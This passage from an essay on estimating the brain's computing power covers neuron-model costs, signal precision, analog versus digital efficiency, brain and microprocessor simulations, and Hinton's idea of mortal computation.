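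The last row comes from *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016), which treats each synapse as a separate compartment with its own currents. Sandberg calculates that, at the thermodynamic minimum energy for erasing a bit, the brain's power supply could erase only 16.6 bits for each operation the model needs. However, he uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, and the minimum at body temperature is about 3 × 10^-21, so the figure should be nearer seven. A 20-watt computer that erased eight bits in each operation could therefore not quite run this model, even if it used the minimum energy for every erasure. Real synapses can run on that power because their channels open and close without calculating anything to eight bits.

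Izhikevich's figure of 13 FLOP assumes a time step of one millisecond. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* (2014), Skocik and Long worked out the time steps each model needs for accurate results, and concluded that Izhikevich's model and Hodgkin-Huxley require about the same amount of computation. By simple arithmetic, Izhikevich's model would require as much as Hodgkin-Huxley if it needed steps of about a hundredth of a millisecond. In *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (2020), Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero found Izhikevich's model the most computationally demanding of those they tested. They concluded that FLOP counts indicate computational demand in theory but are a poor guide to it in practice.

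Both comparisons used neurons that fire regularly, so they do not test Izhikevich's claim that his model can produce many different firing patterns with little computation. They do show that a number of FLOP per millisecond means little without a standard of accuracy. Long time steps may be enough if a brain needs only the right firing rates, but the same equations can take many times more FLOP if it needs the exact time of each spike.

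### Noise and usable precision

The compute required depends on both the number of FLOP and the precision of each one. An analog signal, such as the voltage in a dendrite, can take any value within a range, while a digital signal, such as a bit, takes one of a fixed set of values. A digital copy of an analog signal needs only a finite number of digits, because every physical signal contains noise and digits that describe differences much smaller than the noise are of no use.

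Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much one measurement of a noisy signal can convey. If the noise follows a bell curve, the maximum is

bits per sample = ½ log2(1 + signal power / noise power).

The neuroscientist Christof Koch doubted that variables such as a neuron's voltage have an effective signal-to-noise ratio better than about 100 to 1 in amplitude. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the power ratio is 10,000, and the formula gives ½ log2(10,001), or about 6.6 bits. Koch's own estimate is between 6 and 7 bits. A standard 32-bit number is far more precise.

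Synaptic weights seem to be coarser still. In 2015 Bartol and colleagues measured the sizes of synapses in a piece of rat brain. Some axons made two synapses on the same dendrite, so both synapses had received the same signals. The small difference in size between them indicated how precisely a synapse can set its strength. They concluded that synapses have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. Their standard for "distinguishable" was lenient, requiring only that an ideal observer could tell whether a signal was above or below a given threshold 69% of the time. Carlsmith reports the 4.7 bits as a minimum, but other work he cites estimates that a synapse stores one bit or less, and some synapses may have only two strengths.

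A single spike conveys even less than this about the synapse, because release is unreliable. The chance that a spike triggers release at a given site ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.9. At 0.1, nine spikes in ten deliver nothing, and the strength of the synapse shows up only as an average over many spikes. Averaging reduces noise slowly, because by Shannon's formula one more bit requires about four times as many samples. The next cell can average over a longer time or over more neurons, but both require more spikes.

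Unreliable release might also increase the compute needed to model a synapse, since the program has to draw random numbers. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that a rough version of the randomness would take little compute to generate, and most neural network models leave the randomness out. Brains can also make a synapse reliable by giving it many release sites, which suggests that they tolerate noise at other synapses partly to save resources. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it was an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

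Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, so his estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the simplest model counts 8-bit operations. The guess is reasonable for storing weights but less certain for adding them. If a program divides the range between rest and threshold into 200 steps, it will round any weight smaller than half a step to zero. A thousand such weights would then have no effect in the program, though they would add up in a cell. A program may therefore need more bits for its running totals than the neuron's own precision would suggest.

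### Why analog and digital have different prices

In 1998 Sarpeshkar argued that analog computing is more efficient at low precision and digital computing at high precision. Shannon's formula helps explain why. It implies that carrying b bits on one analog wire requires a signal-to-noise power ratio of 4^b − 1, which is 255 for 4 bits, about 65,000 for 8 bits and over 4 billion for 16. Each extra bit needs about four times the signal power for the same noise, while a digital adder needs just one more copy of the same small circuit. At a precision of a few bits, analog is more efficient because a digital adder takes many transistors, whereas two currents add when they flow into the same wire.

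A mixture of analog and digital can beat either alone. A machine can split an 8-bit number between two analog wires that carry 4 bits each. Each wire then needs a signal-to-noise power ratio of 255, for a total of 510, compared with about 65,000 for a single wire carrying all 8 bits. The machine can also periodically round each signal to the nearest permitted level, which keeps noise from building up from step to step as it would in a purely analog machine. Neurons work somewhat like this. Dendrites add up small currents using almost no energy beyond what it takes to maintain the membrane, and the threshold then turns the result into a spike that keeps its size along the axon.

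Operations that are easy for a neuron can therefore be hard for a digital chip, and the reverse. The voltage across a leaky membrane decays exponentially as charge leaks out, while a program simulating it has to perform a multiplication at every time step. A chip can easily multiply long numbers exactly, but a neuron can't. A FLOP count for a synapse measures the arithmetic needed to imitate it digitally, and there is no reason to expect that count to track the resources the synapse itself uses.

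A FLOP isn't a fixed amount of digital work either. The number of small steps needed to multiply two numbers by hand grows with the square of their length, and multiplier circuits follow roughly the same rule. A 64-bit floating point number has 53 significant binary digits and a 16-bit one has 11, so the longer multiplication takes about 23 times as many small steps. This is partly why Nvidia's B200 has a much higher peak rating at 4 bits than at 16. Comparing an estimate for the brain in 8-bit FLOP with a supercomputer's 64-bit rating therefore makes the brain look harder to match than it is.

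*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, the 2025 paper that estimated the brain's peak rate, makes this mistake when it compares the brain with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming. It labels the comparison as double precision (64 bits) but uses the card's 32-bit rating of 82.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 64 bits, the card runs at one sixty-fourth of that speed, about 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The paper equates the brain with 78,000 of the latest graphics chips, but at 64 bits it would take nearly five million of these cards.

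### Timing to the trillionth of a second

In the same paper, Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics make the most extravagant claim about neural precision in this literature. They estimate that the brain performs between 86 petaFLOP/s (8.6 × 10^16) and 6.24 exaFLOP/s (6.24 × 10^18), and that each operation in their first method has a precision of 34 to 138 bits. Ma and Guo simulate small groups of neurons placed on the surface of a sphere, which they call neural spheres, and find that the groups settle into different repeating patterns depending on when each cell first fires. They propose that the brain stores and processes information in these patterns.

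Their first method, the peak-rate estimate, counts the inputs a neuron adds up before it fires. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, so this is again the simplest model, with about one FLOP per synapse. At ordinary firing rates, its result would roughly match that of the standard multiplication.

Ma and Guo calculate the number of bits by dividing the 20 milliseconds over which a neuron's voltage decays by the shortest interval that could make a difference, then taking the base-2 logarithm. An interval of one picosecond, a trillionth of a second, gives 34 bits. The 138 bits require the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which they treat as the physical limit. They suggest that the true resolution of neurons might lie between attoseconds and picoseconds, based on how quickly ions move through channels.

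A spike can arrive at a slightly different moment without the neuron being able to use the difference. If a spike arrives one picosecond late, the voltage it leaves behind, with a decay time of 20 milliseconds, changes by about one part in 20 billion. By Koch's figure, a neuron cannot resolve differences much smaller than one part in a hundred, so this change is roughly a hundred million times too small to register. Some sensory systems do use spike times accurate to a millisecond or better. By Ma and Guo's formula, a resolution of one millisecond gives 4.3 bits, and a tenth of a millisecond gives 7.6.

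The paper's own model is no finer. It changes the voltage in steps of 0.1 millivolts, with 20 millivolts between rest and threshold, giving 200 levels, or 7.6 bits. Its simulations advance in steps of 0.01 milliseconds, which would amount to 11 bits. The paper also notes that a neural sphere could store an infinite amount of information if time were infinitely divisible. The same is true of any analog quantity without noise, such as the length of a stick.

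Networks amplify small differences, which a defender of the paper could cite in its support. Ma and Guo found that similar starting conditions often led to quite different patterns, and when Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman altered a single spike in a large simulation, the whole network's activity reorganised within half a second. But a network that amplifies a picosecond's difference in its input also amplifies every random disturbance of that size or larger. The resulting pattern then depends on the noise as much as on the input, and later stages cannot separate their effects. Carlsmith takes this sensitivity as some evidence that brains do not rely on very precise spike times, since they keep working despite considerable noise.

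The top figure of 6.24 exaFLOP/s relies even more heavily on the Planck time. Ma and Guo first estimate the brain's storage at 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, assuming Planck-time resolution and a nested arrangement of neural spheres. They then assume that the brain works through all of it every 50 milliseconds, and divide by the 192 bits needed for one operation's two 64-bit inputs and one output. The same formula applied to their conservative storage estimate, 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, gives about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly 900 times less. Neither calculation gives a reason to assume that the brain uses its whole memory every 50 milliseconds.

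Ma and Guo argue that thermodynamics confirms their estimate. Their maximum would require at least 2.37 watts for erasing bits, and they estimate that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, which would make it 79% efficient. With the conservative storage figure, the efficiency falls below 0.1%, so the agreement depends on which of their assumptions one uses. They also concede that their architecture is not well suited to floating point operations and that the brain needs a measure other than FLOP/s.

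### Neither digital nor analog

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar hold that neural computation is neither digital nor analog. A spike is all-or-nothing, unlike a typical analog signal. But the rate and timing of spikes, which seem to be the features that matter, vary continuously, unlike digits. If Piccinini and Bahar are right, the brain runs no digital program whose operations one could count, and a FLOP/s figure cannot literally describe what it does.

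The usual reply is that a digital machine can still approximate any noisy system to within that system's noise. If a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input, a model that differs from the neuron by no more than that variation has captured everything repeatable about it. In 2001, Keat and colleagues came close to this standard with cells in the visual systems of salamanders, rabbits and cats. Their simulated spike trains differed from the real ones about as much as the real ones differed from each other. Results for the cortex are weaker. In one test on cells in a dish, an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 82% of the spikes of one type of neuron and 60% of the spikes of another.

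The reply does not refute Piccinini and Bahar, because a digital program can imitate a process that is not digital. Forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, but, as Carlsmith remarks of a similar inference, that does not mean a hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. If Piccinini and Bahar are right, we cannot determine the brain's FLOP/s from its activity, but we could still ask how many FLOP/s would be enough to imitate it.

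A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as noise. The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that when a neuron responds differently to the same stimulus, the variation may be caused by a change in the neuron's state or in the rest of the brain rather than by chance. Some apparent noise could then be part of the computation, and a model that ignored it would be too crude.

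## Simulating a microprocessor and simulating a brain

It is hard to check whether a neuron model has left out part of the brain's computation, because nobody knows what that computation is. Engineers do know what a computer chip computes, down to the individual transistors, the tiny electrical switches it is made of. They can therefore simulate a chip and compare the computation needed to copy its internal workings with the computation the chip itself does.

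### A chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a simulated chip to test the methods of neuroscience on a system that people fully understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. The Visual6502 team had already photographed the silicon of real chips through a microscope and traced the wiring, finding 3,510 transistors and inferring 1,018 more that the photographs did not show. A program that follows the voltage on every wire reproduces the chip well enough to run its original games.

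Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours. The games ran without a player because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for a joystick. They simulated ten seconds of each game, recorded the state of every transistor, and treated each switch from off to on as a spike. They then applied seven methods that neuroscientists use on brains. In the table, registers each hold one byte, the accumulator is a register for the results of arithmetic, and the decoder turns each instruction into control signals.

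| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors into types by their wiring | Groups that store data, invert signals or control registers | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Jamming one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that every game needs and 186 that only one game needs | The 186 do simple jobs such as addition and are not specific to any game |
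| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences for certain brightness levels | The five examples shown have no direct connection with pixel brightness |
| Looking for joint patterns across 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across the group, as in brains | The simple interactions that produce the patterns |
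| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differ between regions and resemble brain signals | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | Correct links from registers to accumulator and from decoder to status bits | A false link inside the decoder, and a missing one from accumulator to registers |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | What the chip does with those signals |

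None of this explains the chip as an engineering student could, by describing how it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, perhaps adds two bytes, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. Jonas and Kording had complete recordings without noise, so more data would not have helped, but they thought better experiments might have. For example, if the chip had repeated a single operation, jamming transistors would have revealed more about what each one does, and if they had known to expect an adder, they could have searched for one.

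They also warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, and evolution doesn't design things the way a small team of engineers does. But most of the differences they list make the chip the easier case, because it is small, deterministic and built from one kind of part. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules.

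For the question of FLOP/s, the success of the simulation matters as much as the failure of the analysis. The program runs the games from the wiring diagram and a rule for how a transistor behaves, without any description of an instruction, an adder or a game.

### What it costs to simulate the chip

The 6502 works in step with a clock, which ticked about a million times a second in the machines of its day. It takes two to seven ticks to execute one instruction, such as adding one byte to another. With the inferred transistors included, the chip has 4,528. If a simulator updates each of them once per tick, the cost is

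4,528 updates × 2 to 7 ticks = about 9,000 to 32,000 updates per instruction.

A program could do better by skipping transistors whose inputs have not changed. It could also do much worse, since one update takes several operations and a change may have to pass through many transistors within a tick. The actual simulator ran at only 1,000 ticks per second, which suggests that it did worse. If the computer running it executed 10^9 instructions per second, a modest assumption for one processor core, each tick took a million instructions, and each 6502 instruction took two to seven million. Simulating ten seconds of a game would have taken nearly three hours.

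People who want to play old games on a laptop use an ordinary emulator instead, which reads an instruction, looks up what it does and changes a few stored numbers. This might take 30 operations per instruction. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) write in *Whole Brain Emulation* that such a program copies the processor's function but not the electronic workings of its components, because copying those would be inefficient and add little of interest.

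Someone who had only the chip's wiring diagram could correctly work out that 4.5 × 10^9 transistor updates per second are enough to simulate it in real time. But the chip executes at most 500,000 instructions per second, and an emulator could keep up with it using about 10^7 operations per second. The simulation therefore gives a valid upper bound on the computation needed to match the chip, but that bound is hundreds of times higher than what an emulator needs and thousands of times higher than the number of instructions the chip executes. The ratio also varies between machines, and Carlsmith's figure for a V100 was about 200,000.

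The 6502's own FLOP/s is even harder to define, because the chip has no floating point unit. It can add and subtract bytes, and programs have to build floating point arithmetic from those steps. If a routine takes 1,000 ticks for one floating point addition, the chip delivers 1,000 FLOP/s. A routine that takes half as many ticks delivers 2,000 on the same chip. Counting only the floating point operations that the hardware performs directly gives zero. A transistor-level simulation performs 4.5 million updates for each FLOP that the slower routine delivers. The chip's FLOP/s thus depends on the programmer's skill, even though engineers know everything about the hardware.

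The ratio for the 6502 is not evidence of how large the ratio is for a brain. A neuron may be more like an instruction than a transistor, in which case simulating neurons would waste little computation. The emulator needs little computation because its author knows which details of the electronics do not affect the result. The neuroscience methods failed to recover this knowledge from the chip.

### How much detail a brain simulation needs

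Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "scale separation" for the condition that makes it possible to emulate a system with relatively little computation. In a computer, small variations in current do not change the logic operations, so an emulator can work with bits and ignore the currents. A turbulent fluid lacks this separation because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a cut-off somewhere between atoms and whole regions, below which a simplified rule is enough. They don't claim to know where it is, and they say that copying a brain into a computer is infeasible if there is none.

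Their roadmap therefore estimates the computing resources needed at a series of levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop. They give no figures for the two most abstract levels or for the quantum level.

| Level | What the model follows | FLOP/s in real time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of 10^8 groups of neurons | 10^15 |
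| 4 | Firing of every neuron and the state of its synapses | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ions in 10^15 compartments | 10^22 |
| 6 | The above, with about 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^25 |
| 7 | Proteins as well, for about 1,000 substances per compartment | 10^26 |
| 8 | The different states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes are | 10^30 |
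| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 |

Each total is the number of items multiplied by the FLOP needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. For single molecules, 10^25 molecules at 1,000 FLOP each, updated 10^15 times a second, give 10^43. The total listed for spiking neurons is 10^18, but 10^15 connections at 10 FLOP each, updated 1,000 times a second, give 10^19. Sandberg and Bostrom call the estimates "quite debatable" and were more interested in dates, for which a factor of ten mattered little to them.

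The choice of level matters far more. On their faster hardware trend, $1 million would buy enough computing to simulate spiking neurons in 2019 and the chemical level in 2044. The 2019 date proved too optimistic, since at the price Carlsmith used in 2020, $10,000 for 10^14 FLOP/s, a machine with 10^18 FLOP/s cost about $100 million.

Two programs that simulate the same neurons at the same level can also differ widely in cost. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for a program that advances in fixed time steps, which they take from work by the neuroscientist Romain Brette and colleagues. The cost of one simulated second is

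(cost per neuron update × neurons ÷ step length) + (cost per spike × firing rate × neurons × synapses per neuron).

Their example uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds, with each neuron spiking once per second and having 10,000 synapses. With 10^11 neurons, each simulated second involves 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 spike arrivals at synapses. At 13 FLOP per update, as in Izhikevich's model, and one per spike arrival, this comes to 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about seventy times less than the table's entry for spiking neurons. The table's figure is higher because it includes computation for every connection at every step.

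Most of the workshop's participants favoured a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, which corresponds to levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped that more abstract models would be enough. Two others thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, but that a mature system could run mostly at level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute draws the level at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology, with the workshop cited as the reason.

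Sandberg and Bostrom want to copy one particular brain and keep most of that person's memories and skills, and the participants were judging what that would take. Fiala thought it needed at least level 4 and probably the complexity of level 6. A machine that only has to write software or recognise a face could meet a lower standard, so the range from 10^18 to 10^25 is a poor guide to the minimum for task performance. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect early copies to need more detail than later ones, because nobody will have enough experience to know what to leave out. On that view, part of the 10^25 covers detail that later copies could omit.

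### What large simulations have achieved

Researchers have simulated very large networks, though rarely in real time. The table includes three early examples from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, along with a network that has as many neurons as a human brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a cerebellum, 2000 | 244,000, of which 16 in great detail | Cray with 128 processors | 4,500 seconds |
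| Cortical columns, 2006 | 22 million, six compartments each | IBM Blue Gene | 5,942 seconds |
| Izhikevich neurons, 2007 | 8 million | IBM Blue Gene with 4,096 processors | 10 seconds |
| Human-scale network, 2022 | 86 billion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 seconds |

It is easy to overlook these slowdowns when turning a simulation into a FLOP/s figure. Sandberg and Bostrom report that the 2006 simulation used 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron, which is the machine's nominal 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s divided by 22 million neurons. But the machine took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Running in real time would have required up to 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 3 billion per neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons of the same kind would require 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The true amount of arithmetic was probably lower, since few programs use all of a machine's nominal speed.

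Modellers used the early networks to test scale and neural dynamics. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, they generated the differences between neurons at random rather than taking them from scanned tissue. They typically ran a model for a few seconds, long enough to compare it with a biological recording.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai built the human-scale network, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022). They started from scans of one team member. They set the number of neurons in each small block of brain by its volume of grey matter, and used a scan of the nerve fibres to set how likely any two blocks were to be connected. The neurons follow the simple leaky integrate-and-fire rule, with four types of receptor. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when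 they fired 30 times.

Lu and colleagues report 47.8 trillion synapses in their network, no more than half of most estimates for a human brain. The actual number may be even lower. They assign 1,000 inputs to each neuron outside the cerebellum and 100 to each neuron within it, which comes to 23.9 trillion, exactly half the reported total. Perhaps the larger number counts a fast and a slow receptor at the same connection separately.

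The simulation takes surprisingly little arithmetic. At 7 spikes per second, the network handles about 3.3 × 10^14 spikes through synapses in a simulated second. It also updates 86 billion neurons every millisecond, and if each update takes 20 FLOP, the total is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Spread over 65 seconds and 14,012 GPUs, this is about 2 billion FLOP/s from each GPU, although such chips are rated at trillions of FLOP/s. The machine spends most of its time fetching data and delivering spikes. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same run, also identifies GPU memory as the limit on the number of neurons. The GPUs together hold about 224 terabytes, less than five bytes per reported synapse. Engineers are still working on building spiking networks across many chips, the subject of *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025).

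The network's abilities were more modest than its size suggests. Lu and colleagues adjusted the strengths of its synapses until the simulated blood-flow signals matched those from the volunteer's brain scanner, reaching an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. They fitted a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and found that much larger networks drawn from the same distributions gave highly consistent signals. Comparing these signals can therefore hardly distinguish 200 million neurons from 86 billion, so a match gives little evidence about whether the extra neurons do anything useful.

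The team also simulated a task in which the volunteer looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. They had no suitable model for turning an image into neural activity, so instead of giving the network the pictures, they estimated the input to the visual area from the volunteer's own scans, injected it into the simulated area and let it spread. The resulting signals correlated with the real ones at 0.53 on average across the brain, but only at 0.35 in the brainstem. A separate statistical model, trained on the volunteer's real brain activity, then converted the simulated activity into ratings. These correlated with the actual ratings at 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation. A conventional image program could attempt the same prediction from the pictures with a tiny fraction of the hardware.

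Lu and colleagues acknowledge omissions including delays between neurons, many kinds of receptor and channel, and the changes in synapses that underlie learning. Their fibre scans show which regions are connected but not the direction of the connections.

### Worms, flies, mice and people

Hardware stopped being the main obstacle to simulating smaller brains some time ago. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, depending on whether the model treats each neuron as a point or divides it into five compartments. That comes to about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes for the whole brain. One modern GPU can do the arithmetic, but holding the model in memory takes four to seven of the largest they mention, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which has 288 gigabytes.

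The rows for the worm, the fly and the human give a rough scale, calculated by multiplying the same per-neuron figures by each animal's number of neurons. The results are not estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues, whose survey supplies the last column.

| Animal | Neurons | FLOP/s | Memory | What models reproduce so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 10^8 to 10^9 | 5 to 9 megabytes | Zigzag crawling and basic use of the senses |
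| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 4 × 10^10 to 6 × 10^11 | 2 to 4 gigabytes | Neural responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 | 1 to 2 terabytes | Detailed pieces of cortex, as a proof of concept |
| Human | 86 billion | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes | Tests of whether the hardware can cope |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain would take a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which is more than the last row gives. The multiplication leaves out the traffic between chips and is based on human neurons having no more synapses than mouse neurons.

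The worm is the most instructive row because modellers have enough computing power but lack the data they need. Any laptop can supply 10^9 FLOP/s, and biologists have had the wiring diagram for forty years. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combines a simulated nervous system with a simulated body. It can show basic crawling, but not the worm's full range of behaviour, such as seeking out food by smell or learning from experience. Biologists have recorded the behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channel types, so OpenWorm has to borrow values from other species. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram would not predict, because some travel by chemicals released outside synapses.

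Programs that learn from recordings avoid some of these gaps. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of artificial neural network on the brain activity of 284 worms, and the better ones could predict that activity about 20 seconds ahead. The networks have no senses or body, so they don't produce any of a worm's behaviour.

### Why a costly simulation can fail at the task

The chip is the clearest example of how two simulations can use similar amounts of compute and perform very differently. When Jonas and Kording jammed any one of 1,560 transistors, about 44% of those they tested, the simulated chip failed to draw the first frame of any of the three games. The faulty simulation still needed much the same computation as the working one, because it had thousands of transistors to update at every tick.

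Brains tolerate damage far better than chips do, so a brain simulation could probably still work after losing many neurons. It is less likely to work if its connections are wrong throughout. Lu and colleagues' network draws its connections and their strengths from probability distributions, whereas a person's skills depend on which particular synapses are strong. Similarly, a language model with random weights performs as many FLOP per word as a trained one but produces gibberish. Adding receptors, compartments and proteins to a network with random connections would increase the computation it needs by many orders of magnitude without enabling it to recognise a face.

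A simulated brain also needs a simulated body and environment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the body's muscles in detail would take about 10^14 FLOP/s, and that convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several times more. They treat this as negligible next to a brain at 10^18 FLOP/s or above. It is not negligible next to Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, even though the brain does none of this computation. A simpler body and a video-game world would take less computation and might be enough for testing.

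The FLOP/s that a simulation uses is therefore an upper limit on the minimum only if the simulated brain performs the tasks, and no simulation of a human brain has done so. The figure of 10^18 FLOP/s for spiking neurons assumes that spiking neurons are detailed enough, and a working demonstration would need the right connection strengths as well as the hardware.

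## Hinton's mortal computation and the lack of separate software in brains

A computer stores a neural network's connection strengths separately from the hardware that uses them, in a file that any suitable machine can read. In a living brain the two are inseparable, because the strength of a synapse is a physical property of the synapse itself, which also does the computing. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal". If he is right about how brains compute, a brain probably does not have a capacity in FLOP/s in the way that a chip does.

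### Why a chip has a rating

Every digital processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of operations such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A program is a sequence of these instructions, stored in memory as numbers. Two chips with the same instruction set can run the same program and get the same result even if they differ in size, speed and materials, apart from small rounding differences when they add numbers in a different order. A chip with another instruction set can run the program through an emulator, which is how a laptop plays games written for the 6502 processor.

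Because the chip can run any program, engineers can rate its speed without choosing a particular one. Suppose a chip has 500,000 arithmetic units that each finish one operation per clock tick, and its clock ticks two billion times a second. Its rating is 500,000 × 2 × 10^9 = 10^15 FLOP/s. This is an upper limit, and real programs run below it, often far below.

The standard estimate for the brain multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate, much as a chip's rating multiplies its number of arithmetic units by its clock rate. But the clock rate is a property of the chip, while the average firing rate describes how active the brain happens to be. The estimate is therefore more like the number of operations a chip actually performed over some period. Ma and Guo's peak estimate is closer to a rating, but no brain could power that much activity.

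### Where a brain keeps what it has learned

A computer can load a new program without any change to its circuits, but brains learn by changing theirs. Besides adjusting synaptic weights, they make neurons more or less ready to fire, form new synapses and lose old ones. An axon's length and insulation determine how long a spike takes to arrive, and so which spikes arrive together. No part of the brain stores these settings as a list that another part reads and carries out.

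*Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) takes this further, arguing that neural activity uses up the structure it runs on, so that signal and hardware can no longer be told apart. Silicon and copper hardly wear as they compute, so a chip's properties stay nearly constant for years, while living tissue constantly replaces its material. That contrast is sound, but the claim that signal and hardware can't be told apart seems too strong. People remember their childhood homes decades after their cells have replaced most of the proteins involved, so some pattern must outlast the material that carries it. That pattern is the closest thing a brain has to a stored program, although it has only ever existed in one brain.

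### Giving up exact copies

Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Computers have to follow instructions exactly because programmers used to specify every step. A machine that learns from examples could do without this exactness. Its learning procedure can adjust the connections to suit the particular device until the outputs are right, so manufacturers could let every device differ.

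Giving up the separation between software and hardware allows cheaper, more efficient hardware. Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) says digital computers need "high energy and precise fabrication" so that different machines can run exactly the same model. An analog device can multiply by applying a voltage to a conductance, because the resulting current is their product. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his January 2026 lecture at Queen's University, this takes roughly 256 times fewer bit operations per multiplication. That matches the 16 × 16 one-bit steps needed to multiply two 16-bit numbers digitally. At 4 bits, which is closer to the precision of a synapse, a digital multiplier needs only about 16 steps, so the analog advantage shrinks as digital chips move to shorter numbers.

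Learning is the difficult part of mortal computation. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, traces an error backwards through the network to find how much each connection contributed to it. This requires an accurate model of what every part did on the way forward, which is not available for a cheap analog device with unknown quirks. Hinton's 2022 algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward one. The network processes a real example and then a false one, and each layer adjusts its own connections to respond strongly to the real example and weakly to the false one, without needing a model of the other layers. By 2023, however, Hinton conceded that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

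The drawback of cheap hardware is that the learned settings work only on the device that learned them. Copying a person's synaptic strengths into someone else's head would be useless, because the other person's neurons have different properties and connections. When a device fails, its knowledge is lost unless another device has already learned it by imitating the first one's outputs, a method that AI researchers call distillation. Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

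Digital models avoid this problem. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton says engineers can save a network's weights on tape, destroy all the hardware, and later bring the network back on new machines that run the same instruction set. He calls this resurrection and says it makes digital models immortal.

### How much each way of sharing carries

Hinton's main argument for digital systems is that copies of a model can pool what they learn. Engineers can run thousands of copies, show each one different data, and average the resulting weight changes. In his example, a thousand students each take a different university course and, by sharing weights, all learn the content of all thousand courses.

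Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments. In CEOInterviews' clip *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of a digital model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they average their weights. That is as many bits as ten billion sentences, which would take a person about 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds.

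Distillation between digital models transfers less information than sharing weights but more than human teaching. A teacher model that supplies only the correct next word, from a vocabulary of 32,000, conveys at most 15 bits. One that supplies its probability for every word in the vocabulary conveys much more, including the fact that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot. Human teachers can't transmit these probabilities because a listener hears only the word the speaker chose.

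Language also carries little information compared with what a brain stores. Hinton estimates that a person has about 10^14 connections and lives for two billion seconds. Someone who heard a new 100-bit sentence every five seconds of their life would take in 4 × 10^10 bits, or one bit for every 2,500 connections. Language could not transfer one brain's connection strengths to another even if the two brains were built alike.

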